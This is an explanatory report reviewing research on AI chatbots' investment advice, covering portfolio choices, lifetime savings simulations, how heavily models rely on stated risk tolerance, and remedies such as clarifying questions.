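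It also treats the advisers' average as the standard, although their choices were flawed too. Advisers who held more shares in their personal portfolios were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. The advisers all worked in private banking in Western Europe, and over a third of their real clients had more than $30 million. They took the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models did. A model whose recommendation for an ordinary saver differs from theirs isn't necessarily wrong.

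Not all models are cautious, either. In the 2025 version, which tested only ChatGPT and Gemini, the advisers' average choice was 3.68 on the seven-step scale. When the prompt included no personal details about the adviser, ChatGPT averaged 0.19 steps lower and Gemini 1.15 steps lower. In the published study, some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the spread of the advisers' choices.

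### A lifetime of following the advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used prompts written by ordinary people. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot, then to ask how much to spend and how to invest their savings between shares and safer options. The descriptions were short, at 43 words on average, and only a third mentioned an amount in dollars. After discarding 48 unsuitable responses, the researchers simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice from the age of 22 until they died. Each simulated year had five steps:

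1. Start with the person's age, income, employment and savings.
2. Pick a random prompt from a survey respondent in a similar position, and replace the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
3. Send the prompt to GPT-5.2, with a limit of 200 words for the answer.
4. Have a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, convert the answer into amounts for spending, safe assets, diversified share funds, single shares and other risky assets, such as cryptocurrency and gold.
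5. Draw random pay changes, job losses and market returns, and update the person's savings for the next year.

The advice improved on what people were already doing. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and shares made up about 30% of the average respondent's savings. Nearly all the simulated people owned shares, which averaged about 65% of their savings, and this proportion fell after about age 45. Single shares and other undiversified assets made up only about 1% of the total. In every age group, more than a fifth of the respondents had less than $10,000, but almost everyone in the simulation had passed that amount by age 30.

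These figures show what would happen if people followed the advice exactly for decades. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied the advice once to the respondents' real finances, the average proportion in shares rose by only about 5 percentage points.

The advice was worse at adjusting to events. When a simulated person lost a job and about half of her income, the recommended spending also fell by about half, even though she had savings meant for such a loss. In retirement, over 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a well-known rule of thumb, so retirees spent less than they could have afforded.

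GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing, which robo-advisers do automatically. Suppose an investor wants 60% of her money in shares and has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. If the shares rise by 25% and the bonds stay the same, she has $75,000 in shares out of $115,000, or about 65%. To get back to 60%, she would have to sell $6,000 of shares and buy bonds. GPT-5.2 usually advised people where to put new savings without suggesting changes to their existing investments, so their portfolios drifted with the market about twice as much as real households' portfolios do.

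To measure how much saving the advice called for, Choukhmane and colleagues compared it with a standard economic model, in which a person chooses her spending c in each year t to maximise the expected value of

β⁰u(c₀) + β¹u(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

Here u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from spending c, and β is the weight she gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. Most people are a little impatient, so β is normally just below 1. The value that best fitted GPT-5.2's advice was 1.034, as if she valued satisfaction next year 3.4% more than satisfaction today. The researchers suggest that a high savings target could be useful if people tend to save less than they are told to. Anyone who saved the full amount would probably save too much.

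A better prompt corrected some of these faults. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 full details of the person's finances and told it to act as a professional trained in financial planning, the best-fitting β fell to 0.99 and spending dropped less after a job loss, but rebalancing did not improve.

Advice based on women's prompts left the simulated people with 4.1% (about $60,000) less wealth at age 60 than advice based on men's, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended putting less in shares. To find out why, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended share funds came from what men and women had written, and a third from the stated gender alone. Advice based on prompts from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong also led to 4.1% less wealth.

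GPT-5.2 named products that people hadn't asked about. Fewer than 3% of respondents mentioned a particular ticker, but 7% of the answers named a Vanguard product and 3.4% named one from iShares, another large fund brand. Recommending a cheap index fund is much less harmful than recommending a favourite share, but it still directs business to one company over its competitors.

Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice overall. A single answer can still differ somewhat from the average. When the researchers sent GPT-5.2 the same prompt five times, the proportion it recommended putting in shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

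### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the models chose | What the researchers compared it with | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winder and colleagues | Named investments for $10,000 | A fund holding shares worldwide | Too concentrated, too active and too expensive |
| Carlin and colleagues | Shares to beat an index | The S&P 500 and groups of similar shares | Few holdings, high market risk and no clear skill |
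| Baeckström and Matkovskyy | One of seven ready-made portfolios | 190 human advisers | Most models too cautious |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | Amounts to spend, save and invest | People's actual finances and economic theory | Mostly sound, but slow to adjust |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test allowed the models to do. Carlin and colleagues asked for shares that would beat the market, so a model could give the standard advice to buy an index fund only by refusing the request. In the King's study, models had to choose a ready-made portfolio, so they could be too cautious or too bold but could not put a fifth of the money into Nvidia. Winder and colleagues left the models free to choose the wrong level of risk or put too much into one company. But they compared the answers with a fund that held only shares, and none of their five measures would show that a portfolio held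 too little in shares.

The same advice can look bold or cautious depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.2's recommendations in the Choukhmane study were much bolder than the respondents' real portfolios. But between the ages of 25 and 45 they were more cautious than the economic model, which allocates a high proportion to shares early in life because a young person has decades of earnings ahead to make up for losses.

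Differences between models also account for some of the conflict. When Zhi and colleagues gave seven models the same prompts, GPT-3.5 recommended putting more money into shares than into any other type of investment, while GPT-4o favoured savings accounts and Qwen-Plus put 65% into mutual funds. Winder and colleagues' main results come from 2023 chatbots, and none of these studies tested a model from 2026, so nobody can yet say how much of the stock picking they found has disappeared.

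The easiest way for an investor to change the recommended portfolio is to reword the request. Winder and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification, concentration and active management. This cut the weight of single shares and active funds by over 32%, and trend chasing fell to the level of the world fund. The weight of US shares was still about 80%. Fund charges fell by 0.06 percentage points, or $6 a year on $10,000.

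Narrower or vaguer instructions had less effect. When the prompt specified only that the investor didn't want to pay management fees, over 48% of the money still went into single shares and active funds. Zhi and colleagues found that general instructions, such as telling the model to be fair or to think step by step, lowered their Gini index by just 0.02 on average.

When Winder and colleagues asked ChatGPT for investments that would also benefit society, it picked more single shares and active funds, and the portfolios had higher charges and held too much in utilities. Their average rating for environmental and social performance didn't improve, and they earned significantly less for their risk than the world fund.

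Ordinary conversations may produce better portfolios than requests for winning shares. Baldinger (2026) found in *Generative AI and Retail Investment* that real investors who started using an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini moved 7.6 percentage points from single shares towards index funds.

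## Does tailored advice take account of the whole investor?

An index fund avoids the risk of betting on a few companies, but it can still be a bad investment for someone who will soon need the money. Suppose two 35-year-olds each have $60,000 and tell a chatbot they are aggressive investors. One needs the money for a house deposit next year, and the other is saving for retirement in 30 years. The chatbot advises both to put 90% into a fund that tracks the whole market and keep the rest in cash.

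If shares then fall by 40%, each has $38,400 left. The house buyer has lost more than a third of her deposit and has no time to earn it back. The retirement saver can recover her loss if the fund gains an average of only 1.7% a year over the 30 years. Both were honest about their risk tolerance, but the advice did not account for the house buyer's far lower risk capacity.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested language models for what they call heuristic collapse, which is advice that depends on one or two of the client's details and largely ignores the rest. It is hard to spot in a single answer because a model's explanation can mention the client's age, debts and plans even when these don't affect the percentages it recommends.

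### Working out what drove the advice

Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75, who earned between $15,000 and $920,000 a year and had investment timelines from 1–5 years to more than 30. Each client had one of four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. The sampling method covered the full range of each detail and kept the details almost unrelated to one another. Since older clients were no more likely than younger ones to have high incomes, the researchers could separate the effects of age and income.

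They gave the profiles to four OpenAI models: GPT-4o (2024) and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4. Each model had to divide the client's money among 20 products, such as savings accounts, government bonds, share funds, gold and cryptocurrency.

Ross and Lo then grouped the products into seven asset classes and fitted a simpler statistical model to predict each allocation from the client's details. They tried a regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and kept whichever predicted better on profiles not used to fit it. The simpler model accounted for 88% of the variation between clients in GPT-4o's allocation to shares, so it was a good approximation of GPT-4o's behaviour.

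Finally, they measured how heavily the simpler model relied on each detail and scaled these importance scores so that they added up to one. If the resulting shares are s₁, s₂ and so on up to s for the last of k details, the concentration of the advice is

s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

If five details each carry 20% of the weight, the concentration is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If one carries 80% and the other four carry 5% each, it is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. A score of 1 means that a single detail carried all the weight.

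GPT-4o's allocation to shares scored 0.78. The table shows the weight of risk tolerance in each model's advice and how much different clients' portfolios overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in allocation to shares | Weight of risk tolerance in allocation to bonds | Overlap between clients | Overlap with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
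| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Ross and Lo's summary says that most models gave risk tolerance 57% to 88% of the weight, while GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. Their detailed figures are somewhat less lopsided, because that range fits only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano. But in all four models, risk tolerance mattered more than any other detail for both shares and bonds.

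### How much a lopsided score proves

The method doesn't require anyone to know the right portfolio for a client, which is an advantage because many disagreements about chatbot portfolios are about which benchmark to use. Ross and Lo argue that, whatever the right portfolio is, it shouldn't depend almost entirely on one answer.

But the argument still depends on how much each detail should matter, and the details should not all count equally. A client's marital status should count for less than the date she needs her money, and sometimes one detail should dominate. For example, GPT-4o's allocation to tax-advantaged accounts had a concentration of 0.70, mainly because it depended on whether the client was saving for education. The menu included an American college savings plan, which is of little use to clients with other goals.

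Importance scores can also make the other details look less influential than they are. A random forest's scores are based on variance, which squares the size of each effect. Suppose a model's clients are split evenly between aggressive and cautious, and each group is split evenly between long and short timelines. The model puts 50 percentage points more in shares for aggressive clients and 20 points more for those with long timelines. The variance from risk tolerance is (50 ÷ 2)² = 625 and the variance from the timeline is (20 ÷ 2)² = 100, so risk tolerance accounts for 625 ÷ 725, or 86%, of the total importance.

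The concentration is then 0.76, close to GPT-4o's score. But if this model recommends 90% in shares to the retirement saver, it recommends 70% to the house buyer. Holding 70% in shares is still dangerous for someone who needs the money next year, but the lower figure does reflect her timeline.

The choice of invented clients also affects the scores. Ross and Lo used balanced numbers of conservative, moderate, moderately aggressive and aggressive clients. If most real clients call themselves moderate, risk tolerance would explain less of the difference between their portfolios. The sampling method can also produce unlikely people, such as a 75-year-old with an investment timeline of more than 30 years, and it is hard to say what a good adviser would recommend to them.

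The study also offers some evidence that the newest model, GPT-5.4, did consider capacity. How much money the client could easily access mattered most in its allocation to cash, with 30% of the weight. Overall, the study is strong evidence that these models relied most on risk tolerance, but weaker evidence that they ignored the client's other details.

### What web search changed

The researchers had to force the models to search the web, because the models used it for fewer than 1% of clients when search was merely available or encouraged. Forced search led all four models to spread clients' money over more asset classes, although the change in GPT-5.4 was tiny. It also led the three GPT-5.4 models to give different clients more similar portfolios.

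These two effects are partly connected, because two clients who each own a little of everything will have similar portfolios. But GPT-4o's diversification improved the most, yet its portfolios became no more alike. Ross and Lo suggest that searching drew the GPT-5.4 models towards the same set of current products. More diversification isn't always better. A house buyer with all her money in a savings account gets the worst possible score on this measure, though that may be the right place for her deposit.

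Search reduced heuristic collapse in some asset classes but not in others. In GPT-4o's allocations, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% for cash, but only from 88% to 81% for shares. (Ross and Lo report that concentration rose by 16% for shares, but these weights imply a fall of about 16%.) In GPT-5.4 Mini's allocation to shares, the weight of risk tolerance rose by nine percentage points.

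Search improved some models' explanations but not others'. Ross and Lo used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each model's explanations with and without search. The two judges rated GPT-4o's version with search as more relevant to the client only 17% of the time, and its explanations without search more often named particular investments and linked them to the client's details. They rated GPT-5.4 Nano's version with search as more relevant 87% of the time, even though Nano's portfolios were more alike with search than without it. A client who judges the advice by how personal the explanation sounds could easily be misled.

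### Beyond one company's models

Ross and Lo tested only OpenAI's models. Other studies have found similar patterns. In the earliest, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected both risk tolerance and risk capacity but were rather insensitive to the investment horizon, the one detail that separates the house buyer from the retirement saver. Their later study of 32 models, *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, found that advice depended heavily on stated risk tolerance. According to Ross and Lo, the study treats this dependence as broadly appropriate.

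Portfolio theory offers some support for that view. In a standard textbook formula, the best proportion to hold in shares is

(expected return on shares − return on cash) ÷ (risk aversion × volatility²)

If shares are expected to return 4 percentage points more than cash and have a volatility of 20%, an investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 50% in shares, and one with a risk aversion of 4 should hold 25%. The formula doesn't include age or horizon, but it assumes that the investor has no salary and no large bill due on a fixed date. It gives the house buyer the wrong answer because she has such a bill.

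The risk answer also strongly affects the advice current models give. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, described 100 real American households to seven models from five developers, changing only the client's willingness to take risk on a scale from 0 to 10. Moving from 0 to 10 raised the recommended proportion in shares by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. That is a large effect for an answer that people often change when asked again. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any of the 100 households, however young or wealthy.

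An adviser can reasonably keep a client out of shares if she refuses to take any risk. It is harder to advise a client who is willing to take risks she can't afford. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, is more relevant to this second case. It put the same portfolio problem to leading models in the languages of 21 countries and found that they failed to take account of what the household owned and owed, even when the prompt stated it. The advice was nearly the same in every country, although the explanations referred to local conditions.

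Models take account of some facts about the client's life. In the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recommended a smaller proportion in shares as people grew older. Age is a rough guide to when someone will need her retirement savings, but it doesn't show whether a 35-year-old is about to buy a house.

### When the investor says nothing about risk

Many people give a chatbot only a few details, as the short prompts in the Choukhmane study showed, so its advice has to rely on assumptions about the rest.

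Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, tested what models assume by default. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all from 2024, to imagine being an individual investor and fill in a questionnaire from the American broker Charles Schwab, with two questions on time horizon and five on risk tolerance. Each model answered it 100 times. The researchers then repeated the test with one added detail about the investor. The table gives the average risk scores, with higher scores meaning more risk tolerance.

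| Imagined investor | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Risk-averse | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Risk-seeking | 39 | 34 | 39 |
| In her 20s | 30 | 24 | 23 |
| In her 50s | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Below-average wealth | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Above-average wealth | 30 | 31 | 31 |

On Schwab's scale, GPT-4o scored as a moderately aggressive investor by default, and the other two models scored as moderate. GPT-4o's answers varied the most, while Gemini's risk score was the same every time.

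The default time horizon may matter more than the default risk score. Only seven of the 300 completed questionnaires had a horizon of five years or less. If the models also default to a long horizon when they give advice, a house buyer who describes herself as an aggressive investor but forgets to mention that she is saving for a deposit will get advice meant for a long-term investor. She can prevent this by stating when she needs the money and how much of it she can't afford to lose.

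When wealth was the only detail given, it had a large effect, nearly as large as that of the risk label in Gemini and Llama. These models clearly associate having less money with taking less risk. They may give wealth little weight in tests like Ross and Lo's because a stated risk tolerance seems to determine the answer. But Cho and colleagues asked the models to play an investor rather than advise one, so their results don't show how far these defaults carry over into recommendations. The questionnaire also counts investment knowledge and past holdings as part of risk tolerance, which would automatically lower an imagined beginner's score.

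The details people mention in their prompts can make a large difference to how much money they end up with. According to MIT Sloan, in the Choukhmane simulations, advice based on prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice left them with almost $100,000 less at age 60 than advice based on experienced users' prompts.

### Human advisers tailor weakly too

A human adviser would probably ask the house buyer when she needs the money, but human advice is often less personal than clients might expect. *Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?* (Foerster and colleagues, 2017, cited by Bakshi and colleagues) found that advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

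Advisers' own preferences also influence their advice. In *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and ordinary people how much various fictional investors should put into risky assets. Both groups responded to the investors' circumstances broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their answers. The investors' circumstances influenced professionals more than ordinary people, as did the respondents' own income and dislike of risk.

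The private bankers surveyed by Baeckström and Matkovskyy showed a similar habit. Bankers whose own shareholdings were one standard deviation above average had real clients whose shareholdings were about 0.3 standard deviations above average. This could partly be because adventurous clients choose adventurous advisers. The link was weaker among older and more experienced bankers. Gemini showed the same bias when the prompt included the banker's personal details and portfolio, but not when the researchers removed them. ChatGPT showed essentially no bias in either case.

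In a 2026 follow-up, *From Humans to Algorithms*, Rumpf and colleagues compared human advisers with a language model. Bakshi and colleagues report that the model's advice was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as advice from either professionals or ordinary people. This suggests that if a client overstates her appetite for risk, the mistake will do her more harm with a chatbot than with a person. It doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because the humans may have given too little weight to what clients said they wanted.

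The King's College London comparison seems to show the opposite. According to Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k*, most of the AI configurations responded less than the human advisers to differences between clients. The results probably differ because the two studies measured responses to different information. Rumpf and colleagues measured the response to a declared risk tolerance. The King's researchers described each client's age, wealth, income, investment experience and way of life, and asked the adviser or model to judge the client's attitude to investing. A model can respond strongly to a declared tolerance such as "aggressive" and still respond too little to these personal details.

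## How much does advice change when the same investor answers the risk question differently?

Stated risk tolerance mattered more than any other detail in the advice that Ross and Lo tested. Such advice changes with the investor's answer, and many people answer differently when asked again.

### How steady the answer is

In 2007, interviewers for the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances asked American households how much financial risk they were willing to take when saving or investing. The four answers ranged from no risk at all to substantial risk in the hope of substantial returns. Interviewers asked the same households again in 2009. Bakshi and colleagues compared the answers from 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times. In 41% of these households the answer changed, and in 7.5% it moved by at least two levels. The correlation between the two answers was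 0.47, where 1 would mean that the first predicted the second perfectly.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people had good reason to change their minds. In the Federal Reserve's report on the repeat interviews, *Surveying the Aftermath of the Storm*, Bricker, Bucks and colleagues (2011) found that the share of families unwilling to take any risk rose by about 5 or 6 percentage points in most groups, and by 12 points among the families that had fallen furthest in the wealth ranking. But the average answer moved by only about a tenth of a level, so most of the changes must have cancelled out, with some people becoming bolder and others more cautious.

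Answers also change in calmer times. In the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then did so again six months later. Of the 171 people whose answers Bakshi and colleagues used, 36% changed their rating by two points or more, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.57.

People can change their answer to a risk question without changing their attitude to risk. Sahm (2007), in *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, studied 12,003 Americans aged 45 to 70 who had to choose between a secure income and a riskier job that might double or cut that income. When interviewers repeated the question in later years, nearly half changed their answers. Yet a job loss or a serious illness had little effect on their choices, and the changes that Sahm could explain were modest. Sahm's method treats every unexplained change as error, so it could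 miss a real change in attitude.

### Seven models and one changed answer

Bakshi and colleagues tested seven models in October 2026 using 800 of the households surveyed by the Federal Reserve. They wrote two prompts for each household, both giving the respondent's age and education and the household's income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. One prompt included the respondent's 2007 answer to the risk question, and the other included the 2009 answer. The model had to reply with only the percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in shares. For the first 200 households, the researchers sent each prompt twice to see how much the advice varied by chance.

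The table gives the average change in the recommended percentage, in percentage points.

| Model | All 800 households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt sent twice | Per level of the risk answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
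| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

One of the prompts describes a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets. For her, a change of 28 percentage points means moving about $10,400 into or out of shares. If shares then fell by 40%, her loss would differ by about $4,100. But Bakshi and colleagues measured recommendations, not losses, and no client acted on the advice.

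The result changed little when the researchers told the models to act in the client's best interest, let the client describe herself in the first person, or asked for a split between shares, bonds and cash. None of these changes moved any model's average by more than 2.5 points. In the six-month Basel–Berlin data, which the crisis could not have affected, the advice moved by 11 to 18 points on average.

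Any adviser, including a robo-adviser with fixed rules, would have the same problem if it relied this heavily on one answer. When otherwise similar real households differ by one level in their answer, their holdings of shares differ by about 10 points, compared with 20 to 28 points in the models' advice. This comparison is a weak guide to what the models should do, because many households rarely adjust their investments.

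### How far the advice should move

If willingness to take risk matters, advice should respond to it. The right size of the response depends on how much of the answer reflects the client's attitude and how much is noise, such as a passing mood or a misread question. Bakshi and colleagues write the answer x as

x = t + e

where t is the client's true attitude and e is the noise. If the noise is different each time, two answers from the same person have only t in common. The correlation between them then equals the answer's reliability, ρ, which is the fraction of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes. In the Federal Reserve's data, ρ is 0.47.

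The adviser also knows the client's age, wealth and other facts, which predict some of the answer before she gives it. They account for a fraction R² = 0.21 of the variation. If the total variation is 100 units, 47 come from attitude and 53 from noise. The facts already predict 21 of the 47, so only 26 units of attitude remain for the question to reveal. These 26 units are mixed with the 53 units of noise, so the part of the answer that the facts don't predict deserves a weight of

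λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = 0.26 ÷ 0.79 = 0.33

If m is the answer that the facts predict, the best estimate of the client's attitude is

m + λ(x − m)

The answers are numbered here from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk. If the other facts about a client predict a 2 and she answers 2, her estimated risk attitude is 2. If she answers 3 on another day, the estimate rises only to 2.33. A model that adds 28 points in shares for each full level of attitude should therefore add about 9 points for the new answer, instead of 28. An adviser who knew nothing else about her should give the answer a weight of 0.47 instead of 0.33.

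By this estimate, the models' advice moves about three times too far. But a model may already discount the answer for noise, in which case applying λ to its advice would discount it twice. To check, Bakshi and colleagues repeated the test on 200 households, adding a note that answers to the question were very reliable. A model that had been discounting the answer should then have responded to it much more strongly. Five of the seven models hardly changed. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly as with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77% as strongly. With this correction, the estimates range from 2.4 times too far (Claude Sonnet 5.5) to 3.3 times too far (Mistral Large 4).

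That estimate rests on five assumptions:

1. The answer is the client's true attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
2. The noise is also unrelated to the client's age, wealth and other facts.
3. Each extra level of the answer changes the advice by the same amount, whatever the client's other details.
4. The correlation between the two answers measures the answer's reliability.
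5. A model that reads that the answer is very reliable treats it as the client's true attitude.

The third assumption is only roughly right, since the models respond more strongly to younger clients, and their advice levels off when clients claim the greatest appetite for risk. The fifth is impossible to check from outside. The corrected estimate is too high if a model still discounts the answer despite the note, and too low if the note makes it rely on the answer more than usual.

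The fourth assumption matters most, because any real change of attitude between 2007 and 2009 makes the answer look less reliable than it is. The next table shows the results for higher values of ρ, with R² kept at 0.21.

| Reliability (ρ) | Basis for the figure | Weight on the answer (λ) | What a 28-point move should be | How many times too far the models move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | Federal Reserve survey, two years apart | 0.33 | 9 points | 2.4 to 3.3 |
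| 0.57 | Basel–Berlin study, six months apart | 0.46 | 13 points | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.60 | A generous assumption by Bakshi and colleagues | 0.49 | 14 points | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| 0.68 | Average for self-reported risk measures in the Basel–Berlin study | 0.59 | 17 points | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | Higher than any single-question result known to Bakshi and colleagues | 0.75 | 21 points | 1.1 to 1.5 |

A much larger body of data points to the middle of this range. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled surveys of 579,114 people and used a method that separates random error from genuine change. The average reliability of questions about attitudes to risk was 0.61. This average covers attitudes to health and work as well as money, but it suggests that the models move their advice roughly twice as far as they should,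 rather than three times. At a reliability of 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5 might not be overreacting, but the other six models still would be.

### Why younger clients see the largest swings

The advice changed by an average of 20 points between the two answers for households under 40, compared with 10 points for those aged 60 and over. One reason is that younger households changed their answers more often (53% compared with 34%).

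The other reason is how the models treat age. When Bakshi and colleagues varied 100 households' risk tolerance from 0 to 10, the models recommended an average of 85% in shares at 10 for clients under 40, but only 55% for those aged 60 and over. They recommended very little in shares for clients of any age who refused all risk, so a younger client's answer can change the advice much more. Each point on the scale added 8.4 percentage points to the recommended share allocation for the younger group and 5.2 for the older one.

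Limiting how much older clients hold in shares is reasonable because they have less time to recover from a loss. The wider range for younger clients is partly a side effect of that limit, but it also means that the same misunderstanding of the question reduces the accuracy of advice more for a 30-year-old than for a 65-year-old.

Poorer households also had larger swings, at 17 points for the least wealthy third and 11 for the wealthiest. Most of this gap comes from age. The median age was 40 in the least wealthy third and 55 in the wealthiest. Before adjustment, a household with ten times the net worth of another had a swing 2.2 points smaller. With age, income and education held fixed, the difference was 0.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each extra decade of age still reduced the swing by 2.5 points. The study left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets,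 so these results may not apply to the poorest families.

### Warning the model or asking the client

The simplest remedy Bakshi and colleagues tried was a warning in the prompt that the risk answer was not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different answer two years later. The warning reduced the average swing by 4 to 9 points in six models and by 1.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. Some models gave less weight to the risk answer and more to the client's facts, mainly her age.

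The warning also changed the advice for people whose answers may have been accurate. The average recommended allocation to shares rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for those at the two highest levels of risk tolerance. The models were moving everyone towards a middling portfolio instead of tailoring the advice to each client's circumstances.

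More questions should help in principle, because separate errors partly cancel out. If three questions measure the same attitude equally well and their errors are independent, the reliability of their average is

3ρ ÷ (1 + 2ρ) = 1.41 ÷ 1.94 = 0.73

when ρ is 0.47. With many more measures it can be higher still. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* reports that a score built from 39 measures in the Basel–Berlin study had a six-month reliability of 0.85. But the questions have to measure the same thing. When Bakshi and colleagues added three questions about how likely the client was to buy particular kinds of investment, the swings shrank in most models, but so did the differences between clients. The advice became 6 to 12 points more cautious on average and, for six of the seven models, no steadier relative to those differences.

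*GUIDE* (2026) describes a system in which a language model handles the conversation, while a separate program tracks uncertainty about the investor's preferences and uses it to choose the next question.

Bakshi and colleagues got much better results by asking clients one question about their answer. For 200 households, they gave the models the client's previous answer and a new answer one level away. The adviser then asked which statement best described the client's current view and, if it had changed, whether the change was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. In one script the client replied that she had misunderstood and her old answer still held, and in another that she had deliberately changed her mind.

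| What the model had to go on | Unwanted change in advice when the new answer was a mistake | Change in advice when the client meant the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer alone | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The new answer and the reliability warning | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| The clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning halved both the unwanted movement and the response to a real change of mind, because it gave the model no way to tell a mistake from a real change. The question removed nearly all the unwanted movement and kept the full response to a change of mind. All seven models did well. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the improvement came from the client's information rather than the format.

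This was an easy test, however, because the researchers supplied the question and the model only had to follow replies that said plainly whether the client had made a mistake. The test doesn't show whether a chatbot would ask the question unprompted, or how it would handle a client who said she wasn't sure. The question also only works if there is an earlier answer to compare, which a first-time user doesn't have. An investor can supply one by keeping a note of her previous answer and her reasons for it.

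### When steadying the advice overrides the client

A clarifying question can't identify every unreliable answer, because a client may sincerely confirm a view and abandon it a month later. Wealthfront's *Right and wrong reasons to change risk tolerance* reports that the robo-adviser's clients tended to raise their risk scores after the market rose and lower them after it fell. Wealthfront allowed one change a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year to find another investment manager.

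Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) offer a mathematical argument for such limits in *Personalized Robo-Advising*. An adviser who rarely asks about risk works from old information, while one who asks constantly picks up the client's reactions to recent market moves. In their model, the best interval between questions is longer for clients who are more easily swayed by the market. They also calculate that an adviser could improve a client's return for the risk taken by resisting her wish to sell shares in a downturn, assuming that shares then offer a better reward for risk. As a compromise, they suggest keeping the portfolio's proportions steady throughout.

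A client might later be grateful for that resistance, but it still departs from what she asked for. An adviser can assess her risk capacity from facts such as her savings and when she needs the money, but her risk tolerance is for her to state. If she calls herself aggressive but needs her savings for a house deposit next year, her limited capacity justifies recommending fewer shares. Moving a client who has refused all risk from 4% to 22% in shares has no such justification if she meant what she said.

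Even the reliability formula can lead to more risk than a client asked for. If the facts predict a 2 and she answers 1, for no risk, the formula estimates her attitude at 1.67. At 28 points a level, she would get about 19 points more in shares than if the adviser had taken her at her word. The estimate of 1.67 may be right on average for people with her answer and circumstances, but it is too high for those who truly want no risk, and the adviser can't identify them from a single answer.

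Both kinds of error predate chatbots. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, found weaknesses in nine of the 11 risk-profiling tools it reviewed for its 2011 report *Assessing suitability*. It criticised questionnaires whose scoring was too sensitive to individual answers, and firms that failed to identify customers who should have kept their money in cash because they were unwilling or unable to risk a loss.

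One way to limit the damage is to treat requests for less risk differently from requests for more. Revolut lets customers of its robo-adviser switch to a portfolio with less risk than it recommended, but not to one with more. An AI adviser could do something similar by accepting a client's choice of less risk, explaining what it may cost over a long period, and asking a further question before acting on a sudden request for more. Some cautious clients would then choose to hold too little in shares for their own good.

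## Do investors act on AI advice, and what harm has been shown?

Investors act on AI advice, though they usually follow it only partly. The evidence that it has cost them money is much weaker. Some people tell pollsters they lost money, but as of December 2026 there seem to be no publicly reported lawsuits over a loss from a chatbot's investment advice.

### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

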